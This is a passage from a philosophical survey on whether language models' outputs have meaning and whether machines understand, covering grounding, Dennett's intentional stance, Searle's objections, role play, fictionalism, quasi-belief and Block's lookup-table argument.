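Dennett's question about the frog also applies here. A rater who believes the myth will reward the model for repeating it, so perhaps the model's states have the function of tracking what raters believe rather than what is true. Where the raters were right, both descriptions fit the training history equally well. Some later training avoids this problem, for example by rewarding a model only if the program it wrote produces the correct result when run. The reward then depends on a fact about the program rather than someone's opinion, but such facts cover a much narrower range than the things a model writes about.

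Coelho Mollo and Millière also conclude that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding. Some models train on pictures and captions to predict which belong together. A model could do this even if all the pictures were fakes with matching captions, so adding images does not automatically give its states the function of tracking the world. Searle would agree that cameras are not enough, but he thought no other kind of input was enough either.

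They do not claim that language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* asks what successful grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. It would remove one common reason for denying understanding. If a model's states are about horses and Einstein in their own right, a critic can no longer argue that they mean nothing until somebody reads them, and would need to identify something else that the model lacks.

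### The case for meaningless outputs

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models' outputs have no literal meaning. They hold that outputs have literal meaning only if suitable intentions and beliefs lie behind them, and that language models have neither.

They support the first premise with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees something in a window, believes it is a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally takes her to mean that. Most people would still call her statement false. So her intention seems to have determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently. Likewise, whether "There is something in the boot" is about a shoe or a car depends on whether the speaker means to speak Canadian or British English.

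Hattiangadi and Schoubye then argue more generally that any string of sounds or marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so a speaker always has to connect it with one set of conventions. They do not think people do this consciously each time they speak. A child who could not state any convention may still have an implicit intention, which consists in having a thought, for example about bats, that causes her to use the word "bat".

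The examples show that intentions can determine which of a word's existing meanings applies, but not that a sentence without an intention behind it has no meaning. If a railway station's computer, working automatically from sensor data, wrongly announces that the train to York is running late, passengers will say that the announcement was false, though nobody intended to say anything about that train. A defender of the premise can reply that the engineers who recorded the phrases intended passengers to take them as English. Nobody chose a chatbot's sentences in advance, but its developers certainly intended people to take them as English too.

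Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by looking at how models process text. A model breaks text into tokens, which are often not meaningful units, and it starts with the same vector for "bat" whether the sentence is about an animal or cricket. The same type of network can also be trained on proteins or brain scans, and nothing in its calculations indicates which kind of data it has. Its training concerns only which tokens follow which. They argue that any implicit beliefs a model has are about patterns of tokens. When Sita tells someone how to get to New York University by subway, she remembers facts about the subway, whereas a model has only stored information about sequences of tokens.

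Part of this argument is hasty. The vector for "bat" is the same at the start, but the network then combines it with information from the surrounding words, so "bat" in a text about caves and "bat" in a text about cricket lead to different internal states. Describing how a model is trained also doesn't show what the training produces. By the argument's own definition, an implicit belief requires internal states that correspond to things and vary with them. Researchers can investigate whether a trained model has such states for subway stations by examining the model.

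### Their answers to the externalist and the internalist

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue, against Mandelkern and Linzen, that to borrow a name, a speaker has to intend to use it as others do. They cite Saul Kripke, himself a founder of externalism, who said that someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that such an intention, if necessary at all, can only be a very slight one, to be part of the linguistic community, and that nobody has shown that models could not have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that this general intention would not decide whether "bat" meant the animal or the cricket bat on a given occasion.

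The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that no intention is necessary. On their version of externalism, a name used by a system refers to the main causal source of the information the system associates with it. A system may have much false information about Peano and still refer to him, because most of that information can be traced back to him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If most of a model's information under that name came from a famous boxer, the model would refer to the boxer even when telling another Muhammad his credit score. This is a good objection if a model has only one store of information for each name. But if its internal states distinguish the customer in the conversation from the boxer, Cappelen and Dever can reply that those states have different sources.

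Internalists, who include most conceptual role theorists, think that a word's meaning depends on what happens inside the speaker's mind. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply to Piantadosi and Hill by considering "and", the case where conceptual role looks strongest. They grant that the rules for "and" fix its meaning and that a model follows these rules. But an AND gate follows a rule of the same form, they argue, and its states may stand for lights that are on or off. The rule expresses "and" only if the things it joins are already statements that can be true or false. In their view, a model's outputs contain no such statements, so its "and" means nothing either. The reply shows that logical words cannot give meaning to all the others, but anyone who thinks that a model's other words do refer has no reason to accept that its "and" is meaningless.

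They also offer a test of whether meaning makes any difference to a model. If the people who wrote the training texts had spoken English*, a language with the same grammar and word patterns as English but quite different meanings, training would have produced exactly the same numbers and outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models respond to statistics and not to meaning. An externalist, who holds that meaning depends on the outside world, can accept the example but reply that two systems can be identical inside and mean different things, so the model trained on English* would speak English*. Hilary Putnam similarly argued that a brain in a vat, connected to a computer that simulates a world, could have the same inner life as an ordinary person while its word "vat" did not refer to vats.

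Anyone who holds that a chatbot's outputs are meaningless has to explain why people learn so much from them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye borrow another example of Putnam's, in which an ant crawling over sand happens to leave a trail that looks like writing. A passer-by may read the trail as if someone had written an English sentence, though she knows that nobody did. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this ersatz meaning. Similarly, when a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence containing the word "bat", readers take the word to mean the animal because that makes the answer relevant and true.

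The ant would never do it again, but a model answers one question after another with relevant sentences. This reliability comes from texts that people wrote and meant. The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald therefore compare a model to a photocopier, whose copy of *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book on pesticides, is as meaningful as the original. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that the copy means what Carson meant only because the photocopier left her text intact, while a model recombines its sources into sentences that nobody wrote. Even if the comparison works, it shows only that the model's outputs have derived intentionality, which Searle never denied to a computer's symbols.

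Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that meaning belongs to a social practice in which people ask one another for reasons, hold one another to what they have said, and withdraw trust from those who cannot justify it. In a conversation with a language model, only the person does this. No improvement in performance would give the model a place in the practice, though Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could. This account separates responsibility from performance, but it makes meaning depend heavily on how other people treat a speaker, and a prisoner whose testimony no court will accept still means something by it.

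### A body with something to lose

Another group of writers locates what machines lack in the living body. In the extract from his book *Beautiful Particulars* that appeared in the MIT Press Reader in 2026, David Weinberger takes up the German philosopher Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927). As CafeF summarises it, Heidegger noticed that people encounter things in the light of what they are trying to do. An empty jam jar can become a cup when there are no glasses, or a vase for flowers. Weinberger builds on this in steps that run roughly as follows:

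1. Things have meaning for people because they matter to people's plans.
2. Plans matter because they can fail, and because the people who make them will die.
3. This concern has its source in a living body, which has to eat, sleep and avoid pain, and which cares about these things without anyone interpreting them for it.
4. A language model has no living body and nothing to lose.
5. So nothing has meaning for a language model.

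Weinberger adds that such concern is always particular. For example, someone looks for a certain pair of socks in the dryer because it is cold out, or worries about a goldfish because the children would be sad if it died. He concludes that language models are not conscious. The journalist Michael Pollan makes a similar claim in KIOS's *Michael Pollan says AI may 'think' — but it will never be conscious* (2026). He describes any feelings a chatbot reports as weightless because it has no body that can suffer.

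Applied to symbols, this argument risks confusing two senses of "meaning". The jar means a lot to someone who is thirsty, while the word "jar" means a kind of container. A pupil may not care about octagons and still know what the word means. Caring explains why people attend to one thing and not another, and perhaps why they use language at all, but it does not obviously explain how the word "octagon" comes to be about octagons.

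The demand for a body is more convincing as an addition to teleosemantics. A mouse that mistakes a cat for a bush may die, so the mouse's own survival gives a standard for what counts as an error. When a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine, the patient suffers, and the answer counts as wrong because of what people need. This fits the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's claim that a mind emerges only when a living body gives its inner processes urgency, value and stakes, which Eagleman (2026) reports in *'I feel, therefore I am'*, a review of Damasio's latest book. Damasio points out that the nerves that monitor the inside of the body mostly lack the insulation of those for sight and sound, so chemicals in the blood act on them directly and produce states such as hunger and nausea.

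Evidence of this kind shows how feeling works in humans, but it does not show that nothing else could produce feeling. According to The Splintered Mind's *The Appeal of (Semi-?) Biological Naturalism about Consciousness* (2026), anyone who restricts consciousness to living things must prove that some property is biological in a way that ordinary AI systems cannot share, and that consciousness is impossible without it. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposes metabolism, which would have to be defined in a way that excludes a machine drawing power from a solar panel. According to the post, he gives little positive argument that consciousness needs metabolism. Anyone who uses the same property to deny that machines have meaning must also show that meaning needs it, which is less plausible for the word "octagon" than for "pain".

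Having something at stake may not require life either. A mistake could have destroyed the robot that Dennett imagined protecting its sleeping owner. Teleosemantics does not require the robot to mind being destroyed. On that theory, a beaver's slap means danger because of what such slaps have done for beavers, whatever beavers feel. A critic who insists that the robot must feel its losses is making an argument about consciousness, not about the link between symbols and the world. The cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke argues that robots with layered systems for regulating their own bodies might have a basis for both emotion and meaning. Such a requirement would exclude a chatbot, which has no body to regulate, but not every machine.

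## What follows when a machine behaves as if it understands

Daniel Dennett starts with a machine's behaviour, whereas theories of grounding look for what connects its states with the world. He holds that something has beliefs and desires if describing it that way works reliably. If he is right, a machine understands when it behaves as if it does across a wide enough range of situations.

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

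Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, considers how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its next move. One way, which Dennett calls the physical stance, is to apply the laws of nature to the computer's physical condition, tracing every current until the machine prints its reply. This would work in principle, but a computer has far too many parts for anyone to do it. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as predicting that an unplugged computer won't reply.

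Someone who takes the design stance ignores the physical details and assumes the machine will do what its designers built it to do. If they have a chess computer's program, they can follow its instructions and arrive at the same move. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) points out that people take this stance whenever they set an alarm clock, usually without knowing whether it contains springs or chips. The method fails if the clock is damaged or filled with liquid helium.

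By 1971 the best chess computers had become too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. An opponent did better to ask what a good player would do. This is the intentional stance, which works as follows:

1. Treat the machine as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation. A chess computer ought to believe that the pieces are where they are.
3. Work out what it ought to want, such as to win and to keep its valuable pieces.
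4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those desires in the light of those beliefs.

Suppose a chess player leaves a knight where the computer can take it, but the computer would lose a rook three moves later if it did. She predicts that the computer will leave the knight alone because it "knows" about the trap and "wants" to keep its rook. She can make this prediction in a few seconds without knowing any electronics. The method seldom identifies a single move, but it rules out most of the weak ones, and only about half a dozen legal moves in a typical position have any merit.

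In 1971 Dennett claimed only that it is practical to treat such a computer "as if it had beliefs and desires". He thought that calling them beliefs or "Intentional whatnots" made no difference to the prediction. Ten years later he went much further, claiming that there is nothing more to having beliefs than being reliably predictable from the intentional stance. Applied to machines, the argument is:

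1. Something has beliefs and desires if the intentional stance reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour.
2. The intentional stance reliably predicts a wide range of some machines' behaviour.
3. So those machines have beliefs and desires.

A similar argument applies to understanding. Someone who tells a chatbot that a dinner guest is allergic to walnuts can predict that its menu will not include walnut cake, because she assumes the chatbot understood her. She could not get the same prediction by studying the billions of numbers in its network. Tests can show how well such predictions succeed, but it is harder to explain why successful prediction should be enough for belief or understanding.

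### Patterns that a perfect physicist would miss

The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that the intentional stance may be only a shortcut for observers who know too little. He imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict everything people do from the movements of particles. The Martians would no more need the intentional stance to predict people's behavior than an engineer needs it to predict a thermostat's. Perhaps, then, people have beliefs only from the point of view of observers with human limitations.

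Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. Suppose they watch a stockbroker telephone an order for 500 shares in General Motors. They can predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have placed the same order with countless other movements and sounds, and the market would have responded the same way. The Martians would miss what all these movements and sounds have in common, which is that each is a way of ordering 500 shares.

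In another example, Mrs Gardner answers the telephone. She repeats that the caller will be home within the hour with the boss, and asks him to buy wine on the way. Someone who overhears her predicts that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle of wine. A Martian could make the same prediction only by calculating every turn and near-collision on the journey, and the listener's success would look like magic to him.

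In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) explains what makes a pattern objective. He starts with a picture made of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white dots, starting with black, which produces five black bars, but some of the dots are the wrong colour. One could send the picture to somebody else by listing the colour of every dot, which would take 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.

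Sending the rule for the bars and a list of exceptions may take fewer bits than sending every dot. Ten bits can identify any of the 900 dots, because they distinguish 1,024 possibilities. If nine dots are wrong, the exceptions take 90 bits, so the whole message, including the rule, is far shorter than 900 bits. If someone had chosen each colour by tossing a coin, there would almost certainly be no shorter description. Dennett says a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the complete list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

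He applies this to a deterministic world, the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life. The game takes place on a grid of squares, each of which is on or off and has eight neighbours. A square will be on at the next tick if exactly three of its neighbours are on now, will stay as it is if exactly two are, and will otherwise be off. Anyone who knows the present grid can work out the next one without error.

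One could in principle build a chess-playing computer out of patterns on this grid. It might need around ten trillion squares, and at one millimetre per square the screen would be about three kilometres wide. Someone who knew only the rule for the squares would have to apply it to trillions of them for hundreds of thousands of ticks to find the next move. Someone who recognised the chess player could work out White's best move and predict that, and would often be right.

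The example answers the objection that a machine cannot have beliefs because fixed rules determine its every step. The rule determines every square, and the pattern of chess play still exists. But this does not show that the pattern amounts to belief. A short formula can describe a year of tides, and that is no reason to think the sea has beliefs. Unlike the tide formula, the most useful description of the chess player mentions beliefs and goals, but Searle could reply that a description can be short and predict well without being literally true.

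Dennett also accepts that two different patterns may be equally real. Suppose Brown and Jones each interpret the beliefs and desires of a woman called Ella, and both usually predict her behaviour well. They may still disagree about something as serious as whether she intends to kill herself. Even if she does kill herself, Jones could treat this as one of the errors he expected to make, just as Brown does when he wrongly predicts what she will order for dinner. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which interpretation describes her real beliefs.

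Many people take this as a reason to doubt that Dennett is describing belief at all. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett's account treats beliefs as real, and proposes a stricter test. Under this test, a system has a pattern to the extent that a short computer program can translate the system's physical states into that pattern. This would exclude the word processor that Searle claimed to find in his wall, because matching the wall's molecules to the program would take an enormous list of arbitrary labels.

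Dennett's account offers a reply to Dretske, who argued that the meaning of a machine's symbols doesn't explain what the machine does. A restaurant sign that says "Free Lunch" in English will attract a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo. Changing what passers-by take the sign to mean changes the size of the crowd more reliably than changing its colour or typeface. In Dennett's view, a difference that predicts later differences in this way is a cause. If so, meaning can be a cause in both people and machines, even though every step in them is physical.

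### The thermostat's three beliefs

John McCarthy held a similar view about much simpler machines. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), he argues that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps people predict, repair or improve the machine. He concludes that even thermostats "can be said to have beliefs".

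Searle once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. According to Searle, quoted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), McCarthy said it had three: that it is too hot, that it is too cold, and that it is just right.

McCarthy had practical reasons for attributing beliefs to programs. Even someone with the complete text of a program usually cannot see what state it is in at a given moment, and a simulation of the program and its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly. A programmer may find a fault more quickly by asking what false belief the program has and then looking for the code responsible. McCarthy also wanted to know when a customer would be correct to complain that a booking program knows she wants a seat to Boston and could give her one, but won't.

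He also wanted to ascribe mental qualities one at a time instead of asking whether a machine had a mind. A thermostat might have beliefs about temperature without beliefs about its own beliefs, which he thought few machines of his time had. He thought humour and the appreciation of beauty were much harder to reproduce.

Searle objects that real beliefs can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, rational or superstitious, and that a thermostat, a piece of metal on the wall, cannot have such beliefs. He thinks people talk as if machines know or believe things because tools extend human purposes. For example, people say an automatic door "knows" when to open because they installed it to open for them. Searle treats it as a basic fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not, and says any theory that implies otherwise is false. He admits that he asserts this without arguing for it, so his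 objection will not persuade anyone who thinks a thermostat has a very simple belief.

Dennett partly agrees with Searle. He says it is too generous to credit a thermostat with beliefs about heat or boilers, because the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Its state represents at most that something is too high or too low. Dennett then imagines giving the device an eye that can spot shivering people, an ear that can hear complaints about the cold, enough knowledge of geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the ability to choose and buy fuel for the boiler.

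Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without being rebuilt. Eventually the only practical way to interpret its states is as beliefs about the temperature of that room. Dennett says there is "no magic moment" at which a simple thermostat becomes a system that really represents the world. In his view, we ascribe beliefs to people on the same principles, and the differences between people and thermostats, though enormous, are of degree.

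### How people know about other minds

Some researchers at Yale answered the Chinese room by arguing that anyone who credits other people with understanding because of their behaviour must also credit a computer that passes the same tests. Searle calls this the other minds reply, and it follows the same reasoning as Turing's argument about oral examinations.

Searle answers that the issue is what he attributes to other people when he says they have minds, not how he knows they have them. He attributes a mental state, and he designed the Chinese room to show that the right behaviour can occur without it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that understanding is just the behaviour, because behaviour can be good evidence of understanding without being the same thing.

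The other minds reply can also be the claim that behaviour is evidence of understanding, in a person or a machine. How strong that evidence is depends on what else people know. Searle gives two reasons why people readily credit dogs with minds. The dogs' behaviour makes little sense otherwise, and their eyes, noses and skin are made of similar stuff to human ones, so similar causes are probably at work. People may have the first reason to credit a computer with a mind, but not the second.

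Imitation of training texts may also explain a language model's behaviour. A stranger who says she has toothache probably has it, but the same sentence from a language model is very weak evidence of toothache, because its training texts contain many such complaints. Imitation works less well as an explanation when a model finds an error in a program that somebody wrote that morning. The model cannot have copied the answer from a text about that program, although it may have learned to recognise similar errors.

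The other minds reply can therefore show that a critic needs a reason for treating machines differently from people, but it leaves open whether such a reason exists and whether passing a behavioural test guarantees understanding.

### Water running downhill

Searle's objection to the thermostat is that if such a simple device has beliefs, minds are everywhere. Elsewhere he develops this into a reductio, using water as an example:

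1. Suppose that anything that behaves as if it had a mind has one.
2. Water running downhill behaves as if it wanted to reach the bottom and were looking for the easiest way round each rock.
3. Everything else in nature also behaves with some regularity, so one can describe everything as if it were following a rule or pursuing a goal.
4. So everything has a mind.
5. This is absurd, so behaving as if one had a mind is not enough.

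Dennett considered the same problem with the lectern he was speaking from. Someone might say that the lectern believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there, and so correctly predict that it would not move. But she would already have known that and chosen the belief and desire to fit, so the intentional stance would not help her predict anything she couldn't predict without it.

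The same answer applies to water. Suppose a stream runs into a hollow and stops, although rising ten centimetres over the rim would let it run downhill for another kilometre. A hiker who wanted to reach the valley would climb the rim. If we explained the stream's movement by a desire to reach the valley, we would wrongly predict that the water would climb too. We could avoid the mistake by saying that the water wants only to move downwards at each point, but that repeats what gravity already explains.

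Under Dennett's test, something is a believer only if attributing beliefs and desires to it makes its behavior easier to predict. Being hard to predict is not enough. Hurricanes are much harder to predict than thermostats, but attributing beliefs and desires to them does not help forecasters.

Other cases are less clear. An electrician told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one, and that a more obvious path would protect his water pump. Dennett also recommends planting apple trees that are "cautious about concluding" that spring has come, so that a late storm does not destroy the blossom. Both descriptions are useful, and Dennett does not think it worth separating things that really have beliefs from things that people merely find it convenient to describe as having them.

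Dennett's answer to the reductio also has to be consistent with what he says about the Martians. If the intentional stance counts only where physics cannot predict behavior, people would not be believers for the Martians, who can predict everything from physics. Dennett avoids this by saying that the pattern exists whether or not an observer needs it. But then an engineer's ability to explain a thermostat without mentioning beliefs does not show that the thermostat lacks them. Dennett has to rely instead on how rich the pattern is and how much the intentional description simplifies it.

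This gives a scale with no sharp boundary. Water and lecterns are at or near the bottom, thermostats are slightly higher, and people are at the top. The lack of a boundary is not itself a defect, since there is also no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. Searle also accepts that understanding comes in degrees, but unlike Dennett, he thinks a thermostat has none.

Searle's reductio refutes the claim that anything we can describe as if it had a mind has one. It does not refute Dennett's more demanding claim, because water does not meet his conditions. But a critic can accept that the scale measures how useful it is to talk of beliefs and still deny that it measures belief itself. She might point out that Ned Block's imaginary machine would score highly even though it looks up every reply in a vast table.

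### Storms, proofs and games of chess

Searle also uses "as if" to argue against the idea that a computer could understand by simulating someone who understands. A simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet, and he sees no reason to expect a simulation of understanding to produce real understanding. A common reply is that a simulated calculation is a real calculation, just as the list that Chalmers's simulated clerk produces really is in alphabetical order.

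Both examples are correct, so a simulation of something is sometimes the real thing and sometimes not. The same is true of acting. An actor who plays a man whistling on his way to work really whistles, but an actor who plays a surgeon does not operate on anyone, and one who plays a bridegroom does not get married, even if he says all the right words.

Whether an imitation is also the real thing depends on what it imitates. A rainstorm is made of water and gets things wet, while a simulation of one contains only numbers that describe water. An actor playing someone who whistles really whistles, because whistling is just making a certain kind of sound. Actors who exchange wedding vows on stage don't marry, because marriage also depends on the couple's standing and intentions.

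What the simulation is connected to can also matter. An engineer may test an autopilot program on a simulated aircraft and then install it in a real one. The program performs the same calculations in both cases, but it controls a flight only when it is connected to a real aircraft.

The table applies these considerations to several activities.

| Activity | What it requires | What a computer simulation produces |
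|---|---|---|
| Rainstorm | Falling water | Numbers describing rain |
| Proof | Steps that follow from the premises | A proof |
| Chess | Legal moves in a game | Moves that can win the game |
| Translation | A text that matches the original's meaning | A translation |
| Promise | Somebody who takes on a commitment | The words of a promise |
| Understanding | Philosophers disagree | Depends on what understanding requires |

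Proof is the clearest case of an activity that a simulation can perform. If every step follows from earlier ones, the theorem is proved, whether a person or a machine wrote them. Similarly, a person who loses to a computer at chess has lost a game, even if the computer only simulated a player. If playing chess is defined to require wanting to win, the computer does not play, but it still finds the winning moves.

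Translation is less simple because it concerns meaning. A translation has to match the original, and readers who know both languages can check whether it does. In Dneprov's story, the delegates in the stadium produced a correct Russian translation although none of them knew what the numbers they passed on meant. Producing a translation therefore doesn't require every part of the process to understand. It may still require the process as a whole to understand, which is the question the systems reply raised about the Chinese room.

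Words such as "prove" and "translate" can refer to a result or to the process of reaching it. Even if a computer produces a correct proof, a critic can say that it did not prove the theorem as a mathematician does, because it did not grasp why the steps were valid. Similarly, a computer given "2 plus 2 equals?" will print "4", but Searle says it has no idea that "4" means 4.

Understanding has no separate result that we can inspect. A correct summary of a story may come from someone who understood it, but the summary is not the understanding. If understanding consists in being able to explain, draw conclusions and respond to new cases, through the right kind of organisation, then a simulation that reproduced that organisation would understand, just as a simulated game of chess is a real game. If understanding also requires experience, or the brain's particular chemistry, then reproducing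 the organisation would not be enough, just as simulating a rainstorm makes nothing wet. Lerchner argues that simulating consciousness, like simulating a rainstorm, does not instantiate it.

Some supporters of strong AI defend it by saying that minds process information, as computers do and storms do not. Searle replies that "information" is ambiguous. People who read a story process information in the sense that they know what the words are about, and he denies that computers do this. He says computers only take something in, transform it and produce something else, and that stomachs and hurricanes also process information in this weaker sense.

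That is a fair answer to anyone who relies on the word "information" alone, but a functionalist relies on a specific organisation, which a hurricane does not have. The storm example therefore shows that an accurate simulation can lack what it simulates, but not that a simulation of understanding must lack understanding. The calculation example shows only that some simulations are the real thing. Deciding which example simulated understanding resembles first requires an account of what understanding is.

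### Role play, make-believe and quasi-belief

Several philosophers and computer scientists have looked for a way to describe language models without crediting them with human beliefs or dismissing their behaviour. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), the computer scientists Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character, such as a helpful and knowledgeable assistant. People can then use ordinary words such as "thinks" and "wants" for the character without applying them literally to the model.

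Shanahan and his colleagues illustrate the difference with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object at the start and answers questions about it. A language model may write that it has thought of an object without having settled on one. If the user asks it to reveal the object, then returns to the same point in the conversation and asks again, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. They conclude that the model keeps many possible characters available and narrows them down as the conversation continues.

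The example is good evidence that the model's sentence "I have thought of an object" was false. It does not show that models never commit to anything. A model that could write a private note at the start of the game and consult it later would keep to the same object, as a forgetful person might by writing it down.

The comparison with acting is also limited, because an actor who plays a frightened sailor has thoughts and feelings of his own, which may differ from the sailor's. Shanahan and his colleagues do not think a chatbot has a true voice behind its characters, and they write that it is "role play all the way down". Their account therefore needs role play that does not depend on an actor with a mind.

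Role play explains why a chatbot's statement that it fears being switched off is poor evidence of fear, but it is a weaker objection to claims about ability. An actor can play a brilliant mathematician by reciting lines that somebody else wrote. But if members of the audience call out new problems and he solves them, he is doing mathematics while playing the part. Likewise, a model that plays an expert and answers unfamiliar questions correctly has some ability to answer them. Calling the performance role play does not settle whether that ability amounts to understanding, which is the same question that remained open about simulation.

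The philosopher Fintan Mallory, in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), puts the make-believe on the side of the people who use the machine. He argues that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless, because no intention to communicate lies behind them, but that they have meaning within a fiction in which users treat the chatbot as a speaker. In outline:

1. Text has literal meaning only if it comes from something that has suitable intentions or follows the conventions of a language.
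2. Chatbots do neither.
3. So their outputs have no literal meaning.
4. But people learn facts from these outputs by treating them as if they were statements.
5. So people are taking part in a make-believe that gives them knowledge of the real world.

The idea that make-believe can convey facts comes from the philosopher Kendall Walton. For example, someone may explain where the town of Crotone is by saying that it lies on the arch of the Italian boot. The speaker pretends that Italy is a boot only because this is a quick way to give the town's location. Mallory thinks that pretending a chatbot speaks can be useful in a similar way, and compares what people learn from chatbots with what they learn from scientific instruments.

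Fictionalism explains how people could learn from a machine without believing that it understands them. But the conclusion that the outputs are meaningless depends on the first two premises, which externalists reject. The pretence that Italy is a boot also works because the country really is shaped somewhat like one. If it is useful to pretend that a chatbot understands a question about medicine, something about the chatbot must explain why. The pretence may be accurate because the chatbot has states that do much of what understanding does in people. Fictionalism allows people to say that a chatbot "understands" without settling whether it does, but it does not show that the claim is literally false.

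In 2025, David Chalmers introduced the more neutral term "quasi-belief". He says a system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with the corresponding belief, and he defines quasi-desires similarly. Suppose a user planning a journey tells a chatbot that a train leaves at nine. The chatbot recommends an earlier bus to the station, warns against a long breakfast, and changes both suggestions when the user corrects the time to ten. The chatbot then has a quasi-belief about when the train leaves, which the correction changes. Chalmers leaves open whether it also has a belief.

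His definition keeps the part of Dennett's account that people can test and drops the claim that belief requires nothing more. Dennett could say that a sufficiently rich set of quasi-beliefs is a set of beliefs, while Searle could accept that the chatbot has every one of those quasi-beliefs and regard them as another case of as-if intentionality, like the thirsty lawn's. They could agree on every answer the chatbot gave, or would have given to other questions, and still disagree about whether it believes anything.

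The term "quasi-belief" is useful because it separates these issues. Researchers can study whether a model's quasi-beliefs are stable, whether they fit together, and whether they change in response to new evidence. A chatbot that said the train left at nine but planned the journey for ten would have less coherent quasi-beliefs than one that used the same time throughout.

Quasi-beliefs also vary in richness, and even a thermostat's behaviour can be interpreted as showing simple ones. Attributing quasi-beliefs to a chatbot therefore does not by itself distinguish it from a thermostat. One has to say how many quasi-beliefs the chatbot has, how they are connected, and how well they predict what it does. If belief also depends on a system's internal processes, one would also have to examine how the chatbot reached its answers.

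## Whether it matters how the answers are produced

A system's quasi-beliefs depend only on how it behaves and would behave. Two chatbots that would give the same reply to every question therefore have the same quasi-beliefs, even if they work in completely different ways. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues that one of two such systems could be intelligent and the other not. By "intelligent" he means able to think or reason at all.

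Block wants to refute the view that intelligence is a matter of behaviour alone, so he considers a strong version of it. Turing's test depends on a judge, and judges can be gullible. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore leaves out the judge and considers a stricter definition, on which intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. The psychiatrist program doesn't meet this definition, because plenty of remarks would expose it.

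### A machine that looks up every reply

Block then describes a machine that meets the stricter definition for any conversation of up to an hour:

1. Programmers list every series of sentences that people could type in an hour. The list is finite, because people can type only so many letters in that time.
2. They keep each series in which one speaker's contributions are all sensible. To make the replies hang together, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
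3. An interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
4. The interrogator types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, prints the fourth sentence of one of them, and carries on in the same way.

In a smaller version, the programmers store only one reply to each possible remark at each point in a conversation. If the interrogator could choose from only ten remarks at every turn, one turn would need 10 stored replies, two turns 110, three turns 1,110, and twenty turns more than 10²⁰.

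Real conversation offers far more choice. Block cites an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. If an hour allows 100 such sentences, there are (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible hour-long conversations. The smaller version, which branches only on the interrogator's 50 sentences, still needs about 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

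Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a good pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun, for exactly that point in that conversation. His argument runs:

1. The machine would reply sensibly to anything an interrogator typed.
2. All it does is search a list, so it is not intelligent.
3. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence.
4. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

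The table also contains answers to questions that nobody asks, so it would respond correctly to other inputs, a test that the rock and Searle's wall failed.

Block's argument excludes at least one kind of process from counting as intelligent but leaves room for many others. He imagines Martians who write for human journals and make films that people enjoy, but whose minds turn out to process information quite differently from human ones. He says it would be crude chauvinism to decide, because of this difference, that they had never been intelligent.

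### Objections to the table

Block argues that the ordinary concept of intelligence already allows for performances that mislead. He is answering a possible objection that he has invented a new meaning for "intelligent", since people ordinarily judge intelligence by what someone can do. His example is a chess player called Jones, who plays two grandmasters at once, moving second against one and first against the other. Jones waits for the first grandmaster's move and plays it against the second, then plays the second's reply against the first. Both games are brilliant, but Jones is only passing on moves, a trick he found in a comic book. People who learn this stop taking the games as evidence of his intelligence.

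Block also rejects the objection that every machine owes its intelligence to its makers. If engineers built a machine that could learn and solve problems, the intelligence would be the machine's own, just as a child's intelligence is her own although her parents did much to produce it. He adds that the table would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced it, because its processing is too simple. So the fact that nobody wrote a language model's replies in advance doesn't by itself make the model any more intelligent than the table.

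Block admits he cannot say what the missing "richness" of processing consists of, though he suspects it involves general principles of learning and problem solving. He compares himself to someone who rejects a definition of life because it implies that paper clips are alive, which a person can do without having a theory of life. This is a fair defence of a purely negative conclusion, but it provides no test for systems more complex than the table.

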